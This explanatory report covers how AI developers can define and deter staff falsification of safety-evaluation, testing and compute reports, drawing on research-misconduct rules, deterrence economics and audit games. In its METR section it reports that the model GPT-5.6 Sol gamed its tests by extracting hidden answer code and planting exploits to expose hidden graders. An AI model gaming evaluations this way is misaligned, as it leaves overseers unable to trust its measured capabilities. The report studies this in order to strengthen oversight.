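# Deterring staff at AI developers from falsifying safety, testing and compute reports

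## What counts as a falsified internal report at an AI developer

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Meta and xAI, are the companies and laboratories that train large AI models. Their managers and directors rarely test a model themselves. They learn what it can do, how their colleagues tested it and how much computing went into it from internal reports, meaning any records that staff produce for others in the organisation to rely on. Examples include evaluation results, test logs and running totals of computing use. Outside evaluators and regulators depend on the same records indirectly, since much of what a developer tells them originally came from engineers' files.

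When somebody falsifies one of these records, people who rely on it in good faith can release a dangerous model or miss a legal duty. To deter this, an organisation can change what staff stand to gain from good news, make a named person answerable for each report, check reports against the underlying data, protect colleagues who speak up, investigate suspicions, and punish individuals. All of these measures need a definition of the offence. If the definition is too broad, staff will fear punishment for ordinary mistakes and may start to hide them. If it is too narrow, it will miss reports that deceive the reader even though every figure is correct.

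### The path of one result

Developers arrange their reporting differently, so this section uses an invented but ordinary case. An engineer runs a safety evaluation, which is a test of whether a model has a dangerous capability or tendency. Her evaluation has 100 hacking tasks, and her company has decided in advance that a model that solves 60 or more needs extra safeguards before release. She chooses the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the computing budget. A script marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The evaluation produces thousands of pages of transcripts and a single score of 62 tasks solved.

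Her team lead relies on her for nearly everything. He may read a handful of transcripts, but he takes the count, the script and the list of crashed attempts on trust, and writes a paragraph that reports her result alongside those of other engineers. A safety committee of senior staff then relies on his paragraph to advise whether the model needs more safeguards. Its members see a page or a slide. Whoever decides whether to launch relies on the committee's advice and on commercial considerations that the committee did not weigh. The board may hear a single sentence.

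After launch, the company publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and known risks. Customers, researchers and journalists rely on it to judge whether the model is safe to use. A regulator may read the card or a separate filing, depending on local law, to decide whether to ask further questions. By then a phrase such as "above our threshold, with safeguards in place" has replaced the figure of 62 tasks, and almost no reader could work out the figure from it.

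Outside evaluators also rely on the developer's own records. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran its own tests on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but they gave no reliable figure. METR still concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also learned of incidents inside the company from OpenAI. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. Although it changed no conclusion at their request, it warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

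A false statement can enter a report at any stage. An engineer can alter a count, a team lead can drop a caveat he knows is important, and someone drafting the system card can describe a test that never took place. Everyone who handles the report afterward may repeat the false statement believing it is true. Who falsified the report therefore depends on what each person knew when they passed it on.

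### Safety, testing and compute reports

A safety report gives the results of safety evaluations, such as the engineer's 62 tasks. Suppose she wants the model to launch without delay. She deletes eight successful attempts, records them as software crashes, and reports 54 of 92, or 59%. The percentage is correct for the attempts that remain, but the deletions have put the score just under the threshold. In a test of dangerous capability, the temptation is to report a low score, whereas staff who report on a model's general performance have reason to want a high one.

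A testing report records which version of the model staff tested, with which tools and how often, and which planned tests they skipped. Staff could plausibly falsify it by logging that they tested the final version when in fact they ran out of time and tested a version from three weeks earlier. The score in that entry may be accurate, but it belongs to the earlier version.

Compute reports give a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Several laws impose extra duties when this number passes a threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a model's main training run took 9 × 10²⁵, a further run of 2 × 10²⁵ brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. An employee who knows that the second run was part of the model's training but files it under "research experiments" can report only 9 × 10²⁵ and keep the reported total below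 the threshold.

### A definition borrowed from research misconduct

American science already has a workable definition of falsification. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), part 93 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, governs biomedical and behavioural research that the Public Health Service supports. It applies in full to allegations that institutions receive from January 2026 onwards. It will not normally bind an AI developer, but it regulates similar work, in which people run tests and record results that others act on.

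The HHS rule defines falsification as manipulating research materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research is "not accurately represented in the research record". Fabrication, which the rule treats separately, means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. The research record covers much more than published papers. HHS's examples include raw data, laboratory notebooks, progress reports and reports of lab meetings, so a researcher can falsify a record that no outsider will ever see. This breadth is useful for an AI developer, because the slide that goes to the safety committee matters at least as much as the system card.

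The rule covers three culpable states of mind, and one faulty script can illustrate all three. Suppose the script marks any attempt longer than an hour as a failure, which makes the model appear weaker than it is.

- An engineer who writes the script that way to bring the score down acts intentionally, which HHS defines as acting with the aim of carrying out the act.
- If she discovers the fault only afterwards and sends the low score to her team lead anyway, she acts knowingly, that is, with awareness of the act.
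- A team lead acts recklessly if a colleague has warned him that the script may be discarding good attempts and he passes the score on without looking. Recklessness in the rule means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

An engineer who never notices the fault has made an honest error, even if a more careful person would have caught it, and the rule excludes honest error from misconduct. The definition of recklessness includes the word "known", so a team lead has not falsified anything if he should have suspected a problem but did not. He may still deserve criticism or retraining.

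Read literally, the definitions of intention and knowledge concern the act and don't require a wish to deceive. Someone who deliberately deletes eight attempts has acted intentionally even if he sincerely believed that they were invalid. He has to rely on the exclusion of honest error and differences of opinion, but the rule defines neither term. HHS proposed definitions and then removed them after several commenters objected that they made the regulation no clearer, so investigators have to draw the line case by case.

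A finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, and the institution must prove that the allegation is more likely true than not. The requirement about accepted practices is the hardest to apply to AI. HHS can rely on its funding agencies' rules and the professional codes of an established community, while evaluators of AI models still disagree about basic matters such as how to score an attempt in which the model breaks the rules of the task. A developer can partly address this by writing down, before each test, which attempts will count and on what grounds staff may exclude one, so that reviewers can check for departures from the company's own protocol.

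With these adjustments, an AI developer can define falsification as knowingly or recklessly changing, omitting or inventing data, methods or results so that a report misleads. This definition includes fabrication, and it treats intentional falsification as the clearest case of knowing falsification. It excludes plagiarism, which wrongs an author but does not in itself misinform a safety committee about a model.

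### Selective reporting, weak elicitation and open disagreement

Every summary is selective, but selection can amount to falsification because HHS's definition includes omission. Suppose an engineer runs the same test five times, gets scores between 48% and 66%, and reports 48% as "the result". This is falsification even though 48% is a real score, because she has left out four others that she knows would change the committee's conclusion, and the committee has no way of guessing that they exist. If she had written "lowest of five runs", the committee could have asked for the rest. Similarly, a system card that gives five results out of twenty need not mislead readers about what they have been shown if it says that there were twenty.

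Weak elicitation is harder to classify. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance in a test through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and enough computing power. A model might solve 20 tasks with one attempt and no tools, but 55 with ten attempts and a code editor. If the report gives the conditions of the weaker test, 20 is an honest result from a limited test, and a competent reader will discount it. The report is falsified if its writer describes the test as a best effort while knowing it was not. It is also falsified if staff chose the weak set-up to stay under a threshold and didn't disclose that choice, because they then manipulated the test process in the sense of the federal rule. The logs may look identical whether staff weakened the test deliberately or ran out of time, so weak elicitation needs its own checks.

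Disagreement over method is not falsification as long as it is disclosed. For example, two evaluators may differ over whether a model that refuses a dangerous task has shown that it cannot do it. If the report records both views, or states which one the score follows, nobody is deceived. Without this exclusion, a manager could accuse a troublesome engineer of falsification merely for scoring a test in a way the manager disliked. The exclusion does not cover someone who loses the argument and then secretly rescores the results.

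### A true number with a hidden scoring rule

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a method that readers never see. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. To do this, it gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

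METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it planted exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR then had to decide how to score such attempts, and it calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

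| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. The estimate that discards the attempts is particularly shaky because it leaves METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of its interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

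Suppose a manager received a memo that gave only one of these numbers, both of which are true. If it gave 11.3 hours, she would think the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, as Transformer did when it reported that estimate. If it gave 270 hours, she would think the model could handle nearly seven working weeks of a person's labour.

The memo that gives 11.3 hours meets the definition of falsification if its writer knows that the result depends on the scoring rule and leaves the rule out, because omitting that part of the method makes the report misleading. The omission is defensible when cheating is rare enough to make little difference to the result. In that case, the memo follows METR's standard method, the manager can compare the figure with those for earlier models scored in the same way, and evaluators do not usually attach every alternative calculation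 to a headline result. METR avoided the problem by publishing all three estimates with the rule behind each, and by stating that it considered none of them a robust measurement.

In this example, the model cheated by finding the answers. An engineer who reports the inflated score without noticing this has made an honest error. She has falsified the report if she read the transcripts, saw the exploit and still presented the score as the result of ordinary successes.

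### The nearest cases at AI developers

There is little public evidence that staff at AI developers have falsified reports. One case is an untested allegation in a lawsuit about something else, and another is based on press accounts of remarks by a departing executive.

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in a California court on 9 June 2026. *Complaint, Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, gives his account. Kim joined xAI in April 2024 and began reporting to Jimmy Ba, one of its co-founders, that December. He says that he repeatedly pressed for better safety testing of Grok, the company's chatbot, and that Ba fired him in September 2025, the week he planned to present his findings on Grok's biases to the company's leaders.

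Only one paragraph of the complaint concerns falsification. It alleges that around August 2025, during the release of a model called Grok Code 1, Ba tried to thwart EU safety regulations by "misrepresenting aspects of the model in order to avoid legally required testing". It also alleges that Ba indicated he would rather release an unsafe model than a poorly performing one, and that Musk eventually had to intervene. Financial Express reported that Ba was accused of misrepresenting metrics to avoid auditing, but the paragraph mentions neither metrics nor auditing. It also doesn't specify which aspects of the model Ba allegedly misrepresented, whom he allegedly misled, or which EU provision required the testing. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the alleged statement was an internal report, a filing to a regulator or a remark in a meeting.

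State of mind would also be in dispute. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Musk told Kim in September 2025 that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. If that is true, a court or an investigator would have to ask whether anyone who made a wrong statement about a model knew it was wrong, was indifferent to a known risk that it was wrong, or did not know.

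The lawsuit may never resolve these questions, because Ba is not a defendant and the five counts concern Kim's dismissal: two of retaliation under California's labour code, and one each of wrongful discharge, unfair competition and breach of the duty of good faith. A jury could find for either side without deciding what Ba told anyone about Grok Code 1. Kim, who recently became president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also has a public position on AI safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

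The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 concerns performance, where the incentive was to make the models look strong. Meta released this family of language models in April 2025, and critics soon accused it of gaming the benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times, as he left to found his own company, that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

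If Meta's published figures led readers to believe that one model had earned all the scores, what LeCun describes closely fits the definition of falsification, because the account of the method was false even if each score was genuine. If Meta told readers which version produced which score, the practice was selective reporting, though perhaps still objectionable. LeCun's remarks alone do not settle which it was, and he was leaving the company after disagreements about its direction when he made them. Before he spoke, Meta executive Ahmad Al-Dahle had attributed the gaps between the company's results and other people's attempts to replicate them to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. That explanation does not address whether the team switched models between tests.

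Neither case, as reported, includes a public sanction against a named employee for falsifying a report. Ba left xAI in February 2026, but Financial Express describes this as a return to academic work at the University of Toronto and does not connect it with Kim's allegation. LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and Meta then reorganised its AI work. An engineer elsewhere who heard about the Meta episode would learn that it damaged a whole group's standing, but not what happens to an individual who falsifies a result.

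## Whether falsification pays: the gain, the chance of being caught and the penalty

An engineer tempted to falsify a report faces a possible gain, a chance that the company will find out, and a penalty if it does. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker assumes that people weigh these quantities and commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Offenders can therefore have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. Many people stay honest even when lying would benefit them, so the model best describes staff who are open to temptation, who are the people a deterrent has to influence.

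### The break-even chance of detection

Call the gain from a successful falsification g, the chance that the company catches it p, and the penalty S. If the company catches the engineer, she loses the gain and suffers the penalty as well. Falsifying therefore pays a risk-neutral person, meaning someone who cares only about the average outcome, when

(1 − p)g > pS.

Suppose a bonus and a promotion worth $100,000 depend on a model launching on time, and an engineer would lose $600,000 in unvested shares and future pay if the company dismissed her for falsifying the model's safety evaluation. If the company catches one false report in ten, her expected gain from falsifying is $90,000 and her expected penalty is $60,000, so falsifying pays. If it catches one in five, the expected gain falls to $80,000 and the expected penalty rises to $120,000, so she loses money on average. The expected gain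 and penalty are equal when p = g/(g + S), where p is the chance of being caught, g is the gain and S is the penalty. Here p is 1/7, or about 14%.

The company could double the penalty instead. With p at 0.1 and S at $1.2 million, the engineer weighs an expected gain of $90,000 against an expected penalty of $120,000 and should report honestly. In theory this works nearly as well as doubling the chance of detection, but it leaves a falsifier with an expected loss of $30,000 rather than $40,000, because a higher p also makes her more likely to forfeit the bonus. In Becker's model, the offender keeps the gain even after a conviction, so the penalty there corresponds to g + S in this example. For a risk-neutral offender, doubling that sum has exactly the same effect as doubling p.

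Detection costs money. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, the authorities can get the same deterrence for less by lowering the chance of conviction and raising the penalty in proportion. In the extreme case, they would catch almost nobody and ruin the few they caught. An employer can't raise the penalty very far. It can dismiss a person, withhold her shares and perhaps sue her, but it can't take more than she has.

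This ceiling matters most for the people with the most to gain. Suppose a research lead's shares would rise in value by $2 million if the model launched, and he risks the same $600,000 penalty. He would break even at a 77% chance of being caught (2/2.6). Few companies could hope to catch that share of false reports, so the practical remedy in his case is to reduce the gain.

A company can also undo the deterrent by punishing honest people. Suppose it catches 20% of falsifiers but wrongly dismisses 10% of honest engineers, perhaps because its investigators treat mistakes as lies. An honest engineer then expects to lose $60,000 and a falsifier expects to lose $40,000, so honesty is the worse choice. With these figures, the deterrent works only if the company wrongly dismisses fewer than about 7% of honest staff. This is a practical reason, besides fairness, to keep honest error out of the definition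 of falsification.

### Why certainty counts for more than severity

Criminologists have found that the chance of detection and the penalty are not near substitutes in practice, although the formula treats them that way. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's *Deterrence*, a later chapter on the same evidence, concludes more narrowly that the certainty of apprehension deters, and that this evidence does not establish whether mandatory imprisonment after an arrest adds anything.

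Several of the imprisonment studies that Nagin considers convincing found little or no response to harsher penalties. Lee and McCrary found no meaningful drop in offending at age 18 in Florida, where punishment becomes much more severe at that age. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. Helland and Tabarrok did find an effect in California, where people who risked a very long sentence on their next serious conviction had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group. However, the cost of imprisoning people for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit.

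In a randomised trial, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found a strong response to a much milder threat: people paid overdue court fines when they faced imminent jail, even for a short period. Nagin infers that severity has diminishing returns, so that introducing a short sentence where there was none deters some people, but adding years to a long sentence deters hardly anyone. The trial also shows that the certainty of being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows. A developer that reliably catches false reports but does nothing about them should not expect to deter much falsification.

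Results on policing differ from these results on sentences. In a randomised experiment that Nagin describes, police doubled their patrols at high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

Becker knew of the general belief that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and he explained it by offenders' taste for risk. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1.4 million and a one-in-five chance of losing $700,000 both carry an average loss of $140,000, but a cautious person fears the first more. If offenders respond more to the chance of a loss than to its size, they must, on balance, like risk. That may be true of some burglars, but there is no obvious reason to assume it of people who evaluate AI models.

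Nagin offers an explanation that applies better here. Much of the punishment offenders fear is informal, such as the censure of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing, and an arrest can lead to this regardless of the sentence. Similarly, an engineer whose colleagues learn that she invented a test result may struggle to find work in a small field, whether the company takes $50,000 or $500,000 of her shares. The size of the formal penalty matters less when discovery alone does so much harm.

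Still, most of this research concerns street crime, and office fraud may respond differently. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but crimes like fraud were less affected, according to an account that Nagin cites. Patrols deter partly because people can see them, and they don't cover office records. Fraudsters may still have feared discovery, since banks, employers and customers could check accounts after the police had gone. The episode suggests that a developer needs checks designed for records and should not rely on a general sense of being watched to deter falsification.

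Punishing a falsifier also takes several steps. Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is the product of the chances of apprehension, prosecution, conviction and sanction. Suppose a developer checks 30% of its reports, its checks expose 70% of the false ones they cover, and its investigators punish the falsifier in 60% of those cases. The developer then exposes 21% of false reports but punishes only 12.6% of falsifiers. If a falsifier loses the bonus whenever the developer exposes the report, her expected gain is $79,000 and her expected penalty is $75,600, so falsifying still pays slightly.

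### What staff believe about the risk

Staff have to guess p, the chance of being caught. If a company catches 20% of false reports but its engineers believe it catches 5%, they weigh an expected gain of $95,000 against an expected penalty of $30,000 and conclude that falsifying pays.

Experience can make people worse at judging their chance of being caught. According to passages from Nagin's 2013 review quoted in the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022), novices and people who have never offended see more risk than experienced offenders do, and success or failure at avoiding arrest changes how people judge the risk. If a company catches one false report in ten, nine out of ten first-time falsifiers face no consequences. The company therefore has most to gain from catching people early, before they start to think that slightly adjusting a score is safe.

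A developer can try to correct staff's guesses about their chance of being caught by telling them how many reports it checked last quarter and what the checks found, but it is uncertain how much this would change behaviour. In a US survey, Hjalmarsson found that young men's estimates of their risk of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of adult criminal responsibility, but she found no convincing change in the offences they reported. *Arrested Development* (2016), a critique that Justin Pickett co-wrote, argues that a set of 2015 recommendations on how police should deter crime was premature, and that researchers first need to better understand how people perceive sanctions. Publicising checks costs little, so it is worth trying, but a company should not cut the checks on the assumption that publicity will replace them.

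### The inspection game

In Becker's model, the offender takes the probability of being caught, p, as given. In a company, however, someone has to decide whether each check is worth the effort, and that decision depends on how much falsification they expect. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose one engineer either reports honestly or falsifies a report, and one company either accepts the report as written or audits it by comparing it with the underlying records or repeating the test. An audit costs the company c. If the company misses a falsehood, it loses L, which is larger than c. For simplicity, assume that an audit always exposes a false report in time to prevent the harm.

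| | Company audits | Company does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer reports honestly | Engineer: 0. Company: −c | Engineer: 0. Company: 0 |
| Engineer falsifies | Engineer: −S. Company: −c | Engineer: +g. Company: −L |

If the company audits everything, the engineer reports honestly, and the company then has no reason to pay for audits. If it stops auditing, she falsifies, and audits become worthwhile again. The game is therefore stable, or in equilibrium, only when each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

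Let the company audit a share a of reports. An engineer who falsifies can expect (1 − a)g − aS, and an honest one gets nothing. These are equal when

a = g/(g + S),

which is the break-even chance from Becker's model. Now let a share f of reports be false. An audit always costs the company c, while accepting a report costs it fL on average. These are equal when

f = c/L.

With the same gain and penalty as before, the company audits one in seven reports. If an audit costs $20,000 and a missed falsehood costs $1 million, staff falsify 2% of reports.

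The penalty S does not appear in the formula for f. If the company doubles S to $1.2 million, the audit rate that keeps staff indifferent falls from 1/7 (about 14%) to 1/13 (about 8%), and staff still falsify 2% of reports. The harsher penalty makes falsifying less attractive, but the company then audits less, and the two effects cancel out.

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, uses this prediction to explain why many field studies failed to find less crime where punishment was harsher. Rauhut's 2006 slides, *Crime and Punishment*, compare Becker's model with the inspection game and quote Tsebelis's blunt 1990 statement of the result, "Penalty has no impact on crime". Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, states the general principle that in this game each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

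By the same principle, a company that wants less falsification has to change its own incentives to audit. Halving the cost of an audit halves the share of false reports, from 2% to 1%. L matters just as much, and it should be measured as the loss to whoever decides on audits. Suppose a missed falsehood costs the company $1 million, but the product manager who pays for audits bears only $100,000 of that in his own budget. He has no reason to audit until 20% of reports are false. If most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, even its chief executive may audit less than would be best for the public.

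The prediction rests on strong assumptions. Managers don't compute equilibria, and many will keep auditing at last year's rate out of habit. As long as the audit rate stays the same, a higher penalty deters falsification as it does in Becker's model. But someone may later cut the audit budget, believing the new penalty has solved the problem. A board can check its records for this by comparing the number of audits before and after the company announced a tougher policy.

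### Committing to an audit rate

The company can escape the equilibrium by setting its audit rate first, announcing it and sticking to it. The rate has to be above g/(g + S). At 20%, an engineer who falsifies a report can expect $80,000 in gains and $120,000 in penalties, so a risk-neutral engineer reports honestly.

In the model, committing to audit 20 of every 100 reports saves the company about $1.6 million. Without a commitment, the company audits about 14 of the 100 for $286,000, and staff falsify two. On average, 1.7 of these go undetected and cost about $1.7 million, which brings the total to about $2 million. With the commitment, the company spends $400,000 on audits and receives no false reports. The avoided loss is about 15 times the cost of the six extra audits.

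*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, describes this as leadership, in which the inspector leads by announcing a strategy and committing to it. In one of its models, the person under inspection can manipulate data to conceal illegal actions, which is close to the situation here. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the idea to inspections that sometimes raise false alarms, and finds that the inspected party still complies under reasonable assumptions.

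The promise is hard to keep because once staff report honestly, every audit comes back clean and looks like a waste of $20,000. A manager facing a launch deadline will be tempted to skip the next one, and if staff notice, the company is back in the original game. The company therefore has to take the decision away from people who would benefit from skipping audits. For example, its board could set aside an audit budget that product teams can't spend on anything else, and have someone outside those teams choose by lottery which reports to audit.

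A fixed number of audits can also run out before the year ends. The mathematician Bernhard von Stengel analysed a game with a limited number of inspections and found that, by committing to a strategy in advance, the inspector can keep the other side honest as long as inspections remain. If a developer budgets for 20 audits a year and staff know that it used the last one in October, audits no longer deter them in November. A separate random draw for each report avoids this, because every report then has the same 20% chance of being audited, however many earlier reports were audited.

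Committing to a level of enforcement in advance also reduces flexibility. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* considers cases in which enforcement can still repair the harm, as when a company corrects a false report before launch. In such cases the enforcer may either commit first or wait and match its effort to the actual level of offending. A developer can combine the two by setting a fixed rate of random audits for all reports and adding audits wherever something looks wrong. It should budget for the extra audits separately. Otherwise a quarter with many investigations will use up the money for random audits, and staff whose reports look normal will face no risk of being audited.

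The audit rate also needs a margin, because audits miss some false reports. If an audit exposes only 60% of the false reports it examines, a 20% audit rate gives a p of 12%, which is below the break-even point. The company would need to audit about 24% of reports. Gains also vary between people. With perfect audits and a $600,000 penalty, a 20% rate deters anyone who stands to gain less than $150,000. A company that sets its rate by the average bonus will fail to deter the people who stand to gain the most.

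### How much corporate fraud comes to light

A company needs an estimate of p to use any of these formulas, and it cannot get one by counting the cases it has caught. If it caught five false reports last year, p could be 100% or 5%, depending on how many it missed.

Researchers face the same problem with corporate fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) addresses it by using the aftermath of Enron's collapse. Enron, an energy company, failed in late 2001 in an accounting scandal that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large listed US companies had used Arthur Andersen and had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look hard for old frauds. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds at other companies.

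Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients, which had come under extra scrutiny, with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred it, and that came to light between then and the end of 2003. Suppose fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among the former Andersen clients. If 6% of those clients and 2% of the other companies were exposed, ordinary scrutiny must have caught about a third of the fraud at the other companies.

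The actual ratios ranged from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors detected to 0.52 for cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission took enforcement action. The paper's best estimate, which pools the two measures that suit the method best, is that ordinary scrutiny detects 33% of fraud (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 implies that about 10% of large companies were committing such fraud in an average year, including undetected cases.

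The method depends on the two groups being alike, and the paper tests this in several ways. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients scored no worse than other companies on standard measures of suspicious accounting. In 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, frauds were exposed at similar rates at former Andersen clients and other companies. The new auditors probably missed some old frauds, so the share that ordinary scrutiny catches is probably below a third. However, the measure of auditor-detected fraud rests on only 21 cases, and the frauds are alleged, because the companies settled before a court could rule on intent.

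These estimates also vary. In the 2014 draft of their paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that one quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven large companies was engaged in fraud. *Fraud Power Laws*, a study of the size of misstatements, cites estimates that 10% to 22% of companies misreport each year. It also finds that the largest 20% of detected misstatements account for 92% of the total amount misstated. The number of missed cases is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do, since one concealed result about a dangerous capability could matter more than a hundred inflated scores.

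An AI developer should not apply the one-third figure to its internal reports. Listed companies have outside auditors, short sellers and shareholders' lawyers searching their accounts, while only one person may closely read a slide for a safety committee. But a developer can often repeat a test and compare the scores, which is simpler than reconstructing a company's accounts. Its own p could therefore be lower or higher than a third. The estimate for listed companies still shows that experienced, well-paid investigators can miss most of what they are looking for.

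A developer can make the same comparison without waiting for a scandal. Suppose its ordinary procedures expose 10 false reports among 1,000, or 1%. It then picks 200 reports at random, examines them as thoroughly as it can, and finds that six are false, or 3%. Ordinary procedures would seem to catch about a third of false reports. But with only six cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%, so the developer would know that it probably misses some false reports but have little idea how many.

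### Estimating missed cases from two sources

A company with two separate ways to discover false reports can get another estimate from the overlap between what each one finds. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. They catch, mark and release some, then see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose that in one year a developer's re-runs, in which someone other than the author repeats a reported test, expose 12 false reports. Tips from colleagues expose eight, and four reports appear on both lists. Re-runs therefore found four of the eight cases that tips had revealed, or half. If re-runs also find half of all false reports, the 12 they exposed must be half the total, which is 24. In general,

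total = (cases from re-runs × cases from tips) ÷ cases in both = 12 × 8 ÷ 4 = 24.

The developer has found 12 + 8 − 4 = 16 different false reports out of an estimated 24, so it has missed about eight and its overall chance of detection is two-thirds. If investigators punish every author they catch, the chance of punishment is also two-thirds, far above the break-even point of 1/7.

With numbers this small, one case can change the estimate a lot. If only three reports had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 32, with 15 missed. If five had appeared on both, the total would be about 19, with about four missed. A developer with few cases should pool several years before relying on the result, if its checks have not changed much over those years.

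The calculation assumes that re-runs are no more likely to find a case that tips have revealed than any other. This is often untrue, because both sources tend to catch the same easy cases. Suppose the 24 estimated cases are all crude, such as a score that nobody can reproduce and that half the team knows is wrong. There are also 30 subtle cases, in which an engineer working alone weakened the elicitation and logged the weaker set-up as the agreed one. Her colleagues never saw her do it, and a re-run that follows her log gets the same low score. Neither source catches any of these 30 cases, so the estimate is still 24. The true total is 54, and the developer has caught 30% of false reports, not the two-thirds that the estimate implies.

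The estimate is also too low if one source leads to the other. When a tip prompts a re-run, the case appears on both lists and inflates the overlap. The developer should therefore count a re-run only if it chose the report at random, without knowing about any tip. The estimate can be too high if the sources catch different kinds of falsification. If re-runs mostly catch altered scores and tips mostly reveal invented tests, few cases appear on both lists. Cases that both sources tend to miss are more worrying, because they make the checks look better than they are.

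Some kinds of falsification allow a more direct test of the chance of detection. With the board's approval, an organiser could plant 20 false reports in the files and count how many the checks expose. If they expose seven, the chance of detection for falsehoods of that kind is about 35%. The organiser has to withdraw the planted reports before anyone relies on them, and the result applies only to falsehoods like those planted.

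### When a company has found no cases

Some developers may have no known cases of falsification, and the overlap formula then fails because it requires division by zero. Having no known cases doesn't show that nobody falsifies. If staff file ten false reports in a year and the company has a 10% chance of catching each one, it has a 35% chance of catching none of them. If it never checks, it will catch none unless a colleague speaks up.

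Successful deterrence should also produce a count of zero false reports, so the count needs to be given with the number of checks made. Suppose a developer re-runs 50 reports chosen at random and finds no false ones. If a re-run always exposes a false report, the developer can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 6% of its reports are false. Among 1,000 reports, about 60 could still be false. If a re-run exposes only half of the false reports it covers, the limit rises to about 12%. To lower the limit to 1%, the developer would need about 300 re-runs that find no false reports, assuming that a re-run always exposes one.

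## Setting targets and pay so that honest bad news is not punished

An AI developer has more control over what staff gain from a false report than over the chance of catching one, because it sets the thresholds, launch dates and pay. The research lead who stood to make $2 million from a launch would lose money on average by falsifying a report only if his chance of being caught was above 77%. If the company cut his gain from the launch to $200,000 and kept his penalty at $600,000, that figure would fall to 25%.

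### Three tasks over the line

The engineer whose model solved 62 hacking tasks has narrowly missed a pass, since a score of 60 or more means extra safeguards. Suppose those safeguards take six weeks to build. If she reports 59 instead of 62, the launch goes ahead on Monday instead of waiting six weeks. She would have to hide three solved tasks to do this, whereas if the model had solved 85, she would have to hide 26 for the same reward.

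A small lie is also easier to excuse. She can probably dispute three of the 62 successes, perhaps because a tool misbehaved or the model seemed to guess. A colleague who repeats the test may not be able to contradict her. If the model has a 60% chance of solving each task, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about five tasks, so chance could easily explain a score of 59 in the report and 62 in the re-run.

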